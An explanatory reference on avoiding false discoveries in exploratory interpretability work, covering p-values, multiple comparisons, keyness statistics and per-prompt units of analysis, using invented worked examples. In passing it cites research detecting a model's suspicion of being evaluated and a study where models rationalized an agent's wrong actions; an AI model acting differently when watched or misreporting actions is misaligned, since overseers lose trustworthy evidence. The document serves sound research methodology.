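# Checking exploratory claims about language model outputs for false discoveries

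## What exploratory interpretability claims are and how they go wrong

Interpretability research studies how language models produce text. Much of it starts with exploratory analysis, in which a researcher looks through data without a fixed hypothesis to find what might need explaining. This data is usually a probe set, the prompts (often only a few dozen) used to examine the model. A probe set is unrelated to a *probe*, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states.

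Researchers see the results in two forms, ordinary output and readouts. Ordinary output is the text the model writes. A readout is words or text that a tool produces from the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes while the model processes a prompt. Readouts are attractive because they can contain things that never appear in the written answer, but this also makes them harder to check.

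Either form can easily lead to a category-level claim, which is a claim that one whole class of prompts, or of words in the outputs, behaves differently from another. Someone who reads 20 answers about medicine and 20 about law might conclude that the model hedges more about medicine. That conclusion applies to every prompt on the two subjects but is based on only 40. If the difference does not exist across all such prompts, the claim is a false discovery, however clear the difference is in the 40. Exploration is a good way to find hypotheses, but it goes wrong when researchers treat the data that suggested a hypothesis as proof of it.

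### Three tools that turn activations into text

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives a ranked list of words for an activation. A model converts the activation at its final layer into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Activations at earlier layers have no such direct translation, and the lens supplies an approximate one. For each layer it estimates how a tiny change in the activation would shift the final-layer activations at that position and all later ones, then averages the estimate over 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix, J. For an activation h, the readout is

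softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where norm is a rescaling, W is the model's own table for turning final activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher sorts the vocabulary by score and reads the top 10 or 25 entries. Since every entry is a single token, "prompt injection" can only show up as two separate words. In roughly the first third of the layers the readouts are mostly noise, and even further up some of them make no sense to the people who built the lens. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and repeated the core experiments on a different model, expects in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that the lens will be useful mostly for generating hypotheses. Nanda also expects many false positives, some from the method and some from people misreading it.

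A natural language autoencoder produces prose instead of a word list. It uses two language models: a verbalizer, which receives an activation and describes it in writing, and a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from only the description. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that its autoencoders recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The training objective doesn't require descriptions to be true, and many contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Broad themes are right more often than names or quotations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes and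 test the resulting ideas by other methods.

A third approach uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Each feature is only a numbered direction until it is labelled, usually by another language model. In the procedure used in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the labelling model is given 10 random phrases that activate the feature and 10 that do not, and writes a label such as "mentions of dogs". The paper's dictionary has 61,521 labelled features. The method accepts text from any source, including text written by other models, so it can be used to study ordinary outputs as well as a model's own activations. A label is a prediction about when the feature will be active. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues,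 2026) points out that this is evidence of association and doesn't show what the feature does inside the model.

To compare two sets of texts, Jiang and colleagues compute the share of documents in each set in which each feature is active, subtract one share from the other, and look at the features with the largest differences. A language model condenses the top 200 into at most 10 hypotheses, and a second model then checks every response for each hypothesized property. This check is good for catching bad labels but less useful for ruling out chance differences, because it uses the same responses that produced the hypotheses. Chance differences should still be much smaller with 1,000 prompts, the number used in most of their comparisons, than with 20. More generally, a ranking of words, features or themes always puts something first, even if the two groups of prompts do not differ at all.

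### A small data set and a single word

The following data set is invented, and every figure about it is a calculation made for this reference, as opposed to a result from a source. A researcher gives a model 20 prompts on subject A and 20 on subject B. Each prompt yields one output of 100 words, which makes 2,000 words per subject, and there are 400 different words to compare. The researcher wants to know which words the model favours for one subject over the other. (The 100 words could just as well be a readout.)

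Some real experiments use samples of about this size. One experiment with the Jacobian lens used 9 prompts that mention a bereavement, and another used 40 coding prompts in two groups of 20. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) reports its main result on 20 cases per model.

Suppose the word "careful" appears in 10 of the 20 outputs on A and 3 of the 20 on B. The null hypothesis is that the subject has no bearing on whether the word appears. If that is true, chance alone determines how the 13 outputs containing "careful" split between A and B. Drawing 13 outputs at random from the 40 gives a split at least as lopsided as 10 to 3, in either direction, about 4% of the time. This probability, about 0.04, is the p-value.

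Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value more generally as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were correct. A p-value of 0.04 therefore does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 4% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that it is true. A small p-value also does not show which assumption is wrong. It may be the null hypothesis, or the unstated assumption that nobody picked this word out because its p-value was small. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

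Researchers conventionally fix a threshold beforehand, usually 0.05, and call any p-value at or below it significant, or a hit. A hit for a word that does not really differ is a false positive, and with a threshold of 0.05 about 5% of such words will produce one. Power is the probability that the study detects a difference of a stated size if it exists. It rises with the size of the difference and the amount of data, so a small probe set usually means low power.

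### Why most hits can be false

Now the researcher tests all 400 words. Suppose the subject really affects 20 of them, the test has 50% power for those 20, and the threshold is 0.05. The expected result, again calculated for this reference, is as follows.

| | Hits | No hit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that truly differ | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Words that do not differ | 19 | 361 | 380 |
| All words | 29 | 371 | 400 |

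Of the 29 hits, 19 (66%) are false, even though the test's false positive rate is 5%. The 5% is a share of the 380 words that do not differ, while the 66% is a share of the hits. The researcher sees only the hits and cannot tell from the list which 10 are real.

The share of false hits on the list depends on how many words truly differ and how often the test detects a real difference, and nobody knows either in advance. If 100 of the 400 words truly differed and the same test detected half of them, it would give 50 true hits and 15 false ones, so under a quarter of the list would be wrong. If none differed, it would still give about 20 hits, all of them false. An exploratory study is likely to be closer to the second case, because it tests whatever words happen to occur, and nobody had any reason to suspect most of them.

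This is an old argument in medicine. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, works through 1,000 tests, of which 100 concern real effects. With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, the tests produce 80 true hits and 45 false ones, so 36% of the hits are false. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* uses the same numbers but lowers the power to 30%, which it describes as common in neuroscience, and the false share rises to 60%. The false share in the word example is slightly higher still, despite better power, because only one word in 20 truly differs, compared with one real effect in 10 tests here.

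Colquhoun's argument is about single tests and is easily confused with the problem of running many. If the researcher had tested only one word, picked at random from the 400, and got a hit, the chance that the hit was false would still be two in three. Running 400 tests makes it almost certain that there will be hits to write about. Colquhoun calls the share of hits that are false the "false discovery rate", a term also used in work on multiple comparisons. A year later, Colquhoun (2015) conceded in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)* that choosing this term might have been a mistake, because corrections for multiple comparisons don't change the p-value of a single test.

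Even when a reported difference is real, its estimated size is too large on average, because a real difference is more likely to cross the significance threshold when chance has exaggerated it. In Colquhoun's simulations with 78% power, estimates of a true difference of 1.0 averaged 1.14 among the significant results. The exaggeration is worse when power is low.

### The dead salmon

The best-known warning about false discoveries comes from brain imaging. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small blocks, or voxels, and tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in each. Researchers compare each voxel's signal during a task with its signal at rest, which amounts to tens of thousands of tests. In 2009 a group of psychologists ran this procedure on a dead salmon. They scanned it an hour after buying it at a market, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds'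 to Pictures of People*.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to determine what emotion each person must have been feeling. They applied a threshold of p < 0.001, much stricter than 0.05, and ignored any cluster smaller than three voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant, and several of them formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. When they repeated the analysis with two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxels were significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

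Chance can explain the 16 voxels. At a threshold of 0.001, about eight of 8,064 voxels should pass by luck (a calculation made for this reference). Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, so the ones that pass by luck tend to sit next to each other and look like an active brain region.

The group showed the poster at the Human Brain Mapping conference that June, according to Scientific American's *Lessons from a Dead Fish*. It addressed a real habit among imaging researchers of not correcting for multiple comparisons. In a 2010 journal article with the same title as the poster, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted how many imaging papers from 2008 had made the correction. In the journal *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 had (74%). At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 had. Many of the others relied on a strict threshold plus a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues cite simulations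 in which a threshold of 0.005 with a minimum of 10 voxels produced significant clusters in pure noise almost every time. Whether a threshold is strict enough depends on how many tests it has to cover. A 2025 position paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, applies the salmon example to the study of language models.

### Five routes to a false claim

The salmon shows how chance can produce a false discovery, which becomes more likely with every additional comparison. Some comparisons are easy to miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether a model suspected it was being tested. They took descriptions of its activations at 50 random tokens in a transcript, and flagged the transcript if a grading model found signs of suspicion in any of them. If the grader had wrongly flagged just 1% of descriptions, with independent errors, it would have flagged about 40% of transcripts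 that contained no suspicion (a calculation made for this reference). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary, and they tested it on control transcripts of real coding work. It flagged 2 of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rule therefore seems to have produced few false flags there, which they could not have known without the control transcripts.

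Dependent observations make weak evidence look strong. In the invented data set, the 2,000 words on subject A come from 20 prompts, and a text that uses an unusual word once is likely to use it again. If one output on A contains "glacier" nine times and no other output contains it, a test that treats the occurrences as independent, like coin tosses, gives p = 0.004. But only one of the 40 prompts produced the word. Readouts make the problem worse because a tool can take one at every token and layer. A 200-token prompt read at 25 layers gives 5,000 readouts, all from the same prompt.

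A researcher can also choose the categories after looking at the data. For example, the 29 hits might include "perhaps", "might", "careful" and "unclear", all more frequent for subject A, and the researcher might group them as hedging words and conclude that the model hedges more on A. But each word was put in the category because it was more frequent in these 40 outputs, so a test of the whole category on the same outputs is almost certain to show a difference. Brain imaging researchers call this mistake the non-independence error. Bennett and colleagues distinguish it from the problem of many comparisons, because correcting for one doesn't correct the other. Anthropic's researchers made the same kind of selection in the Jacobian lens work, where they compiled a list of words about artificiality from readouts on the same prompts they went on to study. They used the list in an experiment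 that altered the model's activations and observed what it then did, which is a separate source of evidence. Using the list to count how often such words occur in those readouts would have been circular.

A confound is some other difference between the two groups of prompts that produces the result. For example, the prompts on A might be mostly questions and those on B mostly instructions, and questions might draw more cautious answers whatever the subject. More data will not help, because 2,000 prompts with the same flaw would show the same difference with a much smaller p-value. Significance tests of this kind assume random assignment to the groups, as Colquhoun stresses, but a researcher cannot randomly assign a subject to a finished prompt. A researcher can, however, hold the wording constant. In one experiment with the Jacobian lens, two different questions preceded the same passage,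 and the comparison used only readouts from the passage, so the passage's wording could not account for any difference.

A final problem is selective reporting, in which a researcher tries three models, several layers and two ways of counting, then writes up the combination that worked. The p-value may be calculated correctly, but it isn't valid, because the calculation assumes that the results did not influence which analysis was reported. Bennett and colleagues knew of imaging researchers who corrected some comparisons and left others uncorrected, depending on the results. Selective reporting need not be deliberate, and it can be impossible to rule out afterwards. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* gives an unusually frank example. Three language models had to explain the actions of a software agent, and they rationalized its wrong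 actions in 80 to 95% of cases. The 20 cases per model all came from one eight-day period, and the logs do not describe how they were selected in enough detail to rule out cherry-picking. The paper acknowledges that 20 cases per model are too few to support the apparent ranking of the three models, but the selection problem is more serious because it could have biased the 80 to 95% figure itself.

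## Testing whether a word is over-represented

The test on "careful" counted the outputs that contained the word. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, usually count every occurrence instead. They compare the collection under study, called the target corpus, with a second collection, called the reference corpus. A word's keyness is how much more frequent it is in the target than in the reference. In the invented data set, the target can be the 20 outputs on subject A and the reference the 20 outputs on subject B.

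### From counts to a p-value

Suppose the word "risk" occurs 12 times in the 2,000 words on A and twice in the 2,000 words on B. (All figures below for invented counts were calculated for this reference, unless the example comes from a source.) The analysis starts from a two-by-two table.

| | "risk" | Other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject A (target) | 12 | 1,988 | 2,000 |
| Subject B (reference) | 2 | 1,998 | 2,000 |
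| Total | 14 | 3,986 | 4,000 |

If the subject made no difference, the 14 occurrences should divide in proportion to the amount of text. The expected count for any cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. For "risk" that is 2,000 × 14 / 4,000 = 7 on each subject. The log-likelihood statistic, G², measures how far the observed counts (O) are from the expected ones (E):

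G² = 2 × Σ O × ln(O / E)

The two "risk" cells give 2 × (12 ln(12/7) + 2 ln(2/7)) = 7.92. The two cells for other words add only 0.03, and some programs leave them out, so two tools can report slightly different values for the same word. Rayson and Potts, in *Analysing keyword lists*, give the two-cell version because leaving out the other cells hardly affects the ranking of words. Anthony (2023), in *Common statistics used in corpus linguistics*, lists both versions.

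G² compares two explanations of the counts. In the first, the model writes "risk" at the same rate on both subjects, best estimated as 14 in 4,000. In the second, it has a separate rate for each subject, estimated as 12 in 2,000 and 2 in 2,000. The observed counts are about 53 times as probable with separate rates as with a shared one, and G² is twice the natural logarithm of that ratio, or about 7.9. Separate rates always fit at least as well as a shared rate, so we compare G² with the values chance would produce. When the shared rate is correct, G² approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom (one because the second explanation has one extra rate). In that distribution, 5% of values exceed 3.84, 1% exceed 6.63 and 0.01% exceed 15.13. The p-value for 7.9 is about 0.005.

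The calculation also treats the 4,000 words as independent, the assumption that failed for "glacier".

### Rare words

Pearson's chi-squared statistic, the older choice, uses the same table but adds up (O − E)² / E. For "risk" it gives 7.2 and a p-value of 0.007, so the choice of statistic hardly matters here. It matters a great deal for rare words, especially when the target is much smaller than the reference. In *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, Dunning (1993) traced the problem to the use of a normal curve to approximate the distribution of a word's count, which works when the expected count is above about 5. Most words in a text are much rarer than that. In newswire English, words that occur less than once in 50,000 words make up 20 to 30% of the running text, and they include much of the vocabulary that carries a text's content.

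Suppose a word occurs once in a 100-word output and never in 10,000 words from other outputs. The probability that its only occurrence would fall in that output by chance is 1 in 101, or about 0.01. Pearson's statistic is 100, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³, while G² is 9.2, which gives a p-value of 0.002. Both p-values are too small, Pearson's by about twenty orders of magnitude and that of G² by a factor of about four.

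Dunning tested Pearson's statistic and G² on 31,777 words of text from a Swiss bank, looking for pairs of words that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The pairs ranked highest by Pearson's statistic each occurred only once, and one was misspelled ("sees posibilities"). The pairs ranked highest by G² were "the swiss", "can be" and "previous year". Of the 2,693 pairs, only 11 were common enough for Pearson's statistic to be valid, and all 11 contained "the". Rayson, Berridge and Francis (2004), in *Extending the Cochran rule for the comparison of word frequencies between corpora*, later compared the two statistics for keyness and also preferred G² for rare words and for corpora of very unequal size.

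G² is an approximation too, and it is less accurate when the probe set is small. An exact calculation is easy when the two corpora are the same size, because under the null hypothesis each occurrence of a word is equally likely to fall in either corpus, like a coin toss. For a word that occurs 14 times, the exact probability of a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 is 0.013, while G² gives 0.005. The gap is larger for rarer words. If "tariff" occurs three times in A and never in B, G² is 4.2 and p is 0.04, but the exact probability that all three occurrences fall in the same corpus is 0.25. So with equal corpora, a quarter of the words that occur exactly three times and do not really differ would pass the 0.05 threshold on G². To pass the exact test, a word needs at least six occurrences, and if it has exactly six, they must all be in the same corpus. Dunning suggested that exact methods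 might be better still than G², and they take almost no computing time on a few thousand words of text.

### The size of the difference

A small p-value doesn't show that a difference is large. Linguists use several measures of size, known as effect sizes.

| Measure | Calculation for "risk" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | log₂(0.006 / 0.001) | 2.58 |
| Percentage difference | (0.006 − 0.001) / 0.001 × 100 | 500% |
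| Odds ratio | (12 / 1,988) / (2 / 1,998) | 6.03 |

All three express the same fact, that "risk" is six times as frequent on A. The log ratio is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two relative frequencies. Andrew Hardie recommends this form in CASS's *Log Ratio*, an informal introduction from a research centre at Lancaster University, because each additional point represents a doubling. Zero means equal frequency, 1 means twice as frequent and 2 means four times. The odds ratio divides the word's count by the count of all other words in each corpus, then divides one result by the other. Since any one word is a tiny part of a text, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the plain ratio.

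G² grows with the amount of text even when the ratio of a word's frequencies in the two corpora stays the same. Rayson and Potts illustrate this with made-up counts. A word that occurs 100 times in one 10,000-word corpus and 50 times in another of the same size has a G² of 16.99 and a log ratio of 1. If the counts and the corpora are ten times larger, G² rises to 169.90 but the log ratio is still 1. In these larger corpora, a word that occurs 1,000 times in one and 824 times in the other has a G² of 17.01, about the same as the word in the smaller corpora, though it is only 21% more frequent in the first corpus than in the second.

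Real corpora show the same pattern, and in a large corpus a ranking by G² is largely a ranking of common words. *Keyness* (Gabrielatos and Marchi, 2011) compared British broadsheet newspapers from 1993 (96 million words) with those from 2005 (156 million). The word "the" had the second-highest G², at 32,366, although its frequency differed by just 9.7%. The frequency of "Adventists" differed by 2,086%, but its G² was 137. Only three of the top 100 words by G² were also in the top 100 by percentage difference. For two smaller corpora, of 1 million and 6 million words, the lists shared 38 words.

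Small corpora have the opposite problem, because a large ratio can be weak evidence. The observed ratio for "risk" is 6, but a 95% confidence interval from the exact method runs from 1.3 to 55. The data are consistent with a model that mentions risk slightly more often on A and with one that does so fifty times as often. For the word with 1,000 and 500 occurrences, the interval around the ratio of 2 is roughly 1.8 to 2.2. A sixfold difference in a few thousand words can therefore be weaker evidence than a twofold difference in a few hundred thousand, so a ratio should always appear with its interval or at least the two counts.

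### Zero counts and the Dirichlet prior

Many words in a small data set will, like "tariff", occur on only one subject. G² can still be computed for these words because a cell with a count of zero adds nothing to the sum, whereas a ratio would require division by zero.

The usual solution is to replace the zero with a small number, but that number then determines the result. Anthony's formula sheet repeats Hardie's recommendation to add 0.5 to the zero. For "tariff" this gives 3 / 0.5 = 6, the same ratio as for "risk", which is based on nearly five times as many occurrences. Gabrielatos and Marchi replace the zero with 10⁻¹⁹. Their percentage difference then becomes extremely large for every word missing from the reference corpus, so these words rank above all others. In *Effect size measures for Keyword analysis*, a discussion thread for AntConc users, Anthony (2022) objects that the measure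 therefore tends to put extreme outliers near the top.

A better approach is to use what is already known about how common each word is. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) developed a method for this while comparing how Democrats and Republicans talked about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. It first showed how simpler measures fail. Subtracting one party's relative frequency from the other's made "to" look Democratic and "the" look Republican, because common words vary most in absolute terms. With odds ratios, "April" seemed more Republican (7.4 times the odds) than words for babies (5.4 times). Adding 0.5 to the counts still left obscure words at both ends of the list. Removing function words such as "the" beforehand would not have fixed the problem either, because it would have thrown out "her", which matters in a debate about abortion, and promoted "Senate",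 which is merely common in Senate speeches.

Their method adds imaginary occurrences, or pseudo-counts, to both corpora in proportion to each word's frequency in a larger background corpus. Let y be a word's count in a corpus of n words, α its pseudo-count, and α₀ the total of all the pseudo-counts. The smoothed log odds in each corpus are

ln[(y + α) / (n + α₀ − y − α)]

and the difference between the two corpora, δ, is the estimated log-odds ratio. Its variance is approximately 1/(y_A + α) + 1/(y_B + α), which is large when both counts are small. Dividing δ by the square root of the variance gives a z-score, and the z-score ranks the words. The technical name for the pseudo-counts is an informative Dirichlet prior. "Informative" means that they differ from word to word, unlike the flat 0.5.

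To apply this to the invented data, suppose that "risk" makes up 2 in every 1,000 words in a large set of the same model's outputs on other subjects, and "tariff" 1 in every 10,000. With 1,000 pseudo-words in total, "risk" gets 2 and "tariff" gets 0.1.

| | Counts on A and B | Smoothed odds ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "risk" | 12 and 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| "tariff" | 3 and 0 | 31 | 1.1 |

The prior reduces the ratio for "risk" from 6 to 3.5. The ratio for "tariff" is still very large, but its z-score, which accounts for the ratio's uncertainty, is well below that of "risk". The variance formula assumes that real counts are much larger than pseudo-counts, which is not true here, so these z-scores are useful for ranking words but should not be converted into p-values.

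The researcher also has to choose how many pseudo-words to add, because adding more shrinks every difference further. Monroe and colleagues used 500 per party per day. These had almost no effect on topics with a lot of speech and strong party differences, such as defence, but outweighed the data on topics with very little speech. In the abortion debate, adding them replaced function words near the top of the Republican list with stems such as "infant" and "brutal". These results are sensible, but the main evidence for them is that the lists look right to people who know American politics. A researcher who doesn't know what differences to expect from a model cannot check a list that way.

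### What a keyness score should measure

Corpus linguists disagree about which of these numbers should be called keyness. Gabrielatos and Marchi argue that because a keyword is defined as a word with an unusually different frequency, its score should be the size of the difference, and significance should only decide which words are eligible. Hardie argues similarly for the log ratio.

Others reply that different measures suit different purposes. When the target is a particular type of text, G² tends to pick out fairly common words that show how the genre works, while the odds ratio picks out more specialized words that may interest a critic of the content. *Key words when text forms the unit of study* (2020) argues that the right effect size depends on whether the researcher is studying one text, a collection or a large corpus.

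Evert argues in *Measuring Keyness* that significance measures favour frequent words, that effect sizes favour very rare ones, and that a significance filter hardly reduces the bias towards rare words. Evert instead calculates a confidence interval for the log ratio and uses the end nearer to zero as the score, or zero if the interval includes zero. For "risk", the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 5.8, so the score would be 0.4 instead of 2.58. Evert also widens the interval to allow for the number of words tested, and with 400 words "risk" would score zero.

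Gries (2025), in *Not just frequency*, rejects the use of a single score. G² mixes how common a word is with how strongly it is associated with the target, which makes it hard to interpret. Gries proposes measuring frequency, association and dispersion (how evenly a word is spread over the texts) separately. An example uses the academic texts in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English. Thousands of words, including "brucellosis" and "cardiomegaly", tie for first place on association alone because they occur only in the academic texts. A combined score ranks words such as "results", "method" and "conditions" highly, and these are useful across academic subjects. The top 50 words by G² include "of" and "is", as well as "bronchial", which occurs 29 times, all in a single file.

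Gries also offers several formulas for merging the three scores and lets researchers weight them as they like. That flexibility suits someone compiling a vocabulary list for students, but it gives someone testing a claim more ways to arrive at a preferred answer. Much of this dispute is about ranking, because linguists mainly use keywords to decide what to read closely. Rayson and Potts describe the method as a starting point for research and note that no agreed thresholds exist. A claim that a model uses a word more on one subject depends less on the word's rank than on whether the difference exists and how large it might be. Researchers can assess both from the two counts, the size of each corpus, an exact p-value and an interval for the ratio, without settling the argument about keyness.

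### Choosing the reference corpus

The choice of reference corpus can change the answer more than the choice of statistic, because each comparison tests a different claim. Evert gives examples from linguistics. Comparing a single text with a collection shows what the text is about. Comparing left-leaning newspapers with right-leaning ones on the same topic shows how each side frames it. Comparing texts from a technical field with general language shows the field's terminology.

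The same 12 occurrences of "risk" can support very different conclusions. The counts for the second model and for general English in the table below are also invented.

| Reference corpus | "risk" in the reference | Log ratio | G² | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, subject B | 2 in 2,000 words | 2.58 | 7.9 | The model uses "risk" more on A than on B |
| Another model, same prompts on A | 11 in 2,000 words | 0.13 | 0.04 | The model uses "risk" more on A than the other model does |
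| General English | 200 in 1,000,000 words | 4.91 | 57.8 | The outputs on A use "risk" more than ordinary English does |

Comparing the outputs on A with general English gives by far the strongest evidence but the least interesting result, because the comparison cannot separate the possible causes. The outputs could differ from ordinary English because of the subject, the question-and-answer format or the model's usual style. Even on B, "risk" is five times as frequent as in general English.

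If the second model also writes "risk" often on A, the difference between A and B in the first row probably comes from the subject, not from a peculiarity of the first model. The small G² does not prove that the two models use the word at the same rate, since the interval for the ratio of their rates runs from 0.44 to 2.7. To claim that one model distinguishes between the subjects more sharply than another, a researcher has to compare the difference between A and B in each model, which requires outputs from both models on both subjects.

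Rayson and Potts describe a good example of matching the reference to the question. The linguist Jonathan Culpeper wanted to know what distinguishes the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* from one another. He had between 1,293 and 5,031 words of speech for each, about as much text as in the invented data set. He compared each character with all the others in the play. Comparing them with a general corpus would mostly have picked out words typical of Elizabethan verse.

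Both word lists also have to use the same rules for what counts as a word. Rayson and Potts warn that "to-do" and "to do", or "Polish" and "polish", can count as different words in one list and the same word in another. This problem is easy to miss when comparing readouts with ordinary text, because a readout lists tokens, and many models have separate tokens for the same word with and without a capital letter or a preceding space.

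### Ranked lists from readout tools

A readout tool such as the Jacobian lens ranks words by their scores for a single activation. The resulting list resembles a keyword list but contains no counts. The gap between the first and second words may be large or negligible, and the model may never have used either word. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also uses lens rankings without counts. It compares a direction in a model's activation space with the lens's vector for each token, and reports the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. G² requires a two-by-two table of counts, so it does not apply to these rankings.

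To get counts, a researcher has to define an event, such as a token being in the top 10 at a chosen layer and position. Suppose the researcher takes one top-10 list per prompt, and "danger" appears in 12 of 20 lists on A and 2 of 20 on B. A token can appear only once in a list, so the table should compare lists that contain "danger" with lists that do not: 12 and 8 on A, 2 and 18 on B. The shortcut of leaving out two cells no longer works, because it gives a G² of 7.9 while the full formula gives 11.9. With this cutoff, a token that moves from rank 500 to rank 11 counts as absent both times. Any token that enters the top 10 also pushes another out, so a fall in one word's count may only reflect a rise in another's.

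Another option is to keep the scores, which avoids an arbitrary cutoff and uses information from lower ranks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds up the probability that the Jacobian lens assigns to fixed sets of tokens, such as words about evaluation, and measures how well the totals predict a model's behaviour. It takes the layers from a range in Anthropic's earlier work, so the labels in the new experiment could not influence that choice.

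Whatever a researcher counts, the tool may favour some tokens regardless of the prompt. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post about trying to reproduce the Jacobian lens on a small older model, reports that a lens can score well on rank-based measures just by predicting common tokens such as commas and spaces. A bias term shared across the lens's readouts correlated with the logarithm of token frequency at 0.656. In one variant that seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers, only nine different tokens ranked first across all the prompts, and all nine were filler. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites similar evidence that readouts from the logit lens, an older tool that applies the model's final scoring step directly to earlier layers, favour certain tokens and are unreliable in early layers.

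General English is a poor reference for a readout because it doesn't show which words the tool produces for almost any input. Readouts from the same tool, model and layers on subject B are a better reference. If "danger" ranks highly on every prompt, it will also rank highly on B, and the comparison will show no difference.

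## Why the prompt, not the word, is the unit of evidence

The G² p-value of 0.005 for "risk" assumes that the model produced its 4,000 words independently. This is like writing each word on a slip of paper, shuffling the slips and dealing 2,000 to each subject. The p-value is roughly the share of deals that would split the 14 "risk" slips at least as unevenly as 12 to 2. But words in real outputs are not independent. They cluster, as "glacier" did, and they form grammatical sentences, which slips dealt at random would rarely do.

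Statisticians call the thing that counts as one independent observation the unit of analysis. With one output for each of 40 prompts, the invented data set has at most 40 independent observations, however many words the outputs contain. (As before, figures for invented data are calculations made for this reference.)

### Nine uses in one output

Suppose that one output, perhaps a paragraph about investment risk, contains 9 of the 12 uses of "risk" on A. The other three uses on A come from three more outputs, and the two uses on B come from two. The word then occurs in 4 of 20 outputs on A and 2 of 20 on B. Fisher's exact test, used earlier for "careful", gives a p-value of 0.66.

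If the 12 uses on A had come from 12 different outputs, the totals would be the same, so G² would still give 0.005. Fisher's test would compare 12 of 20 outputs with 2 of 20 and give 0.002. G² therefore greatly overstates the evidence for a word that clusters in one output and slightly understates it for a word spread evenly across outputs. A stricter threshold would not fix this, because the size of the error differs from word to word.

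The same thing happens in large corpora. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) compared British fiction by men and by women, using about 15.6 million words. The name "Matilda" occurs 408 times in the men's texts and 169 times in the women's, and the G² test gives a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 uses by men are in one text, and only four of the women's texts contain the name. Tests that treat each text as one observation give p-values between 0.19 and 0.78.

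### Four ways to count by output

The simplest remedy is to count the outputs that contain the word, as Fisher's test does. Corpus linguists call the share of texts containing a word its text dispersion, here 0.20 on A and 0.10 on B. Counting this way treats nine uses in an output the same as one, which loses little information when outputs are 100 words long. The comparison is unfair when the outputs on one subject are longer, because a longer text has more chances to include the word.

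Other dispersion measures also account for how many times the word occurs in each output. One of these, Gries's deviation of proportions, compares each output's share of all the words on A with its share of the uses of "risk". The score is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two shares. The output with nine uses has 5% of the words but 75% of the uses, and the score across all the outputs is 0.80. Lijffijt and Gries rescale the score to run from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (all uses in the shortest text), which makes it 0.84. If the 12 uses were in 12 different outputs, the rescaled score would still be 0.42, because 12 uses cannot cover 20 outputs. Rare words therefore always look unevenly spread, so it makes sense to compare scores only between words of similar frequency. Some other dispersion measures run in the opposite direction, with 1 as the most even.

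A dispersion score can warn a researcher about a word, but it is not a statistical test. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test takes into account both whether the word occurs in each output and how often. The researcher ranks all 40 outputs by the word's relative frequency, gives tied outputs the average of their ranks, and adds up the ranks on A. The 34 outputs without "risk" share rank 17.5, the five with one use share rank 37, and the output with nine uses has rank 40. The ranks on A add up to 431, compared with 410 expected by chance, and the exact p-value is 0.50. The output with nine uses has little more influence than an output with one, so a single extreme answer cannot decide the result. Statistical software often uses a normal approximation instead of the exact calculation, which gives a p-value of about 0.37 with this many ties.

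A permutation test compares the observed result with results after shuffling the group labels. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, applies the idea to keyness by shuffling whole documents:

1. For each output, write its number of uses of "risk" and its total number of words on a slip of paper. This makes 40 slips instead of 4,000.
2. Shuffle the slips and deal 20 to A and 20 to B.
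3. Add up the counts on each side and calculate the keyness score, which can be G², the log ratio or almost any other measure.
4. Repeat many times, and find how often the shuffled score is at least as extreme as the real one.

For "risk" the p-value is 0.47, meaning that almost half of the shuffles give a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2. Uneven splits are this common because one output contains nine of the 14 uses. Whichever side receives that output has at least nine, so no shuffle can give a more even split than 9 to 5.

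| Test | p-value with nine uses in one output | p-value with every use in a different output |
|---|---|---|
| G² | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Fisher's exact test on outputs | 0.66 | 0.002 |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum test, exact | 0.50 | 0.002 |
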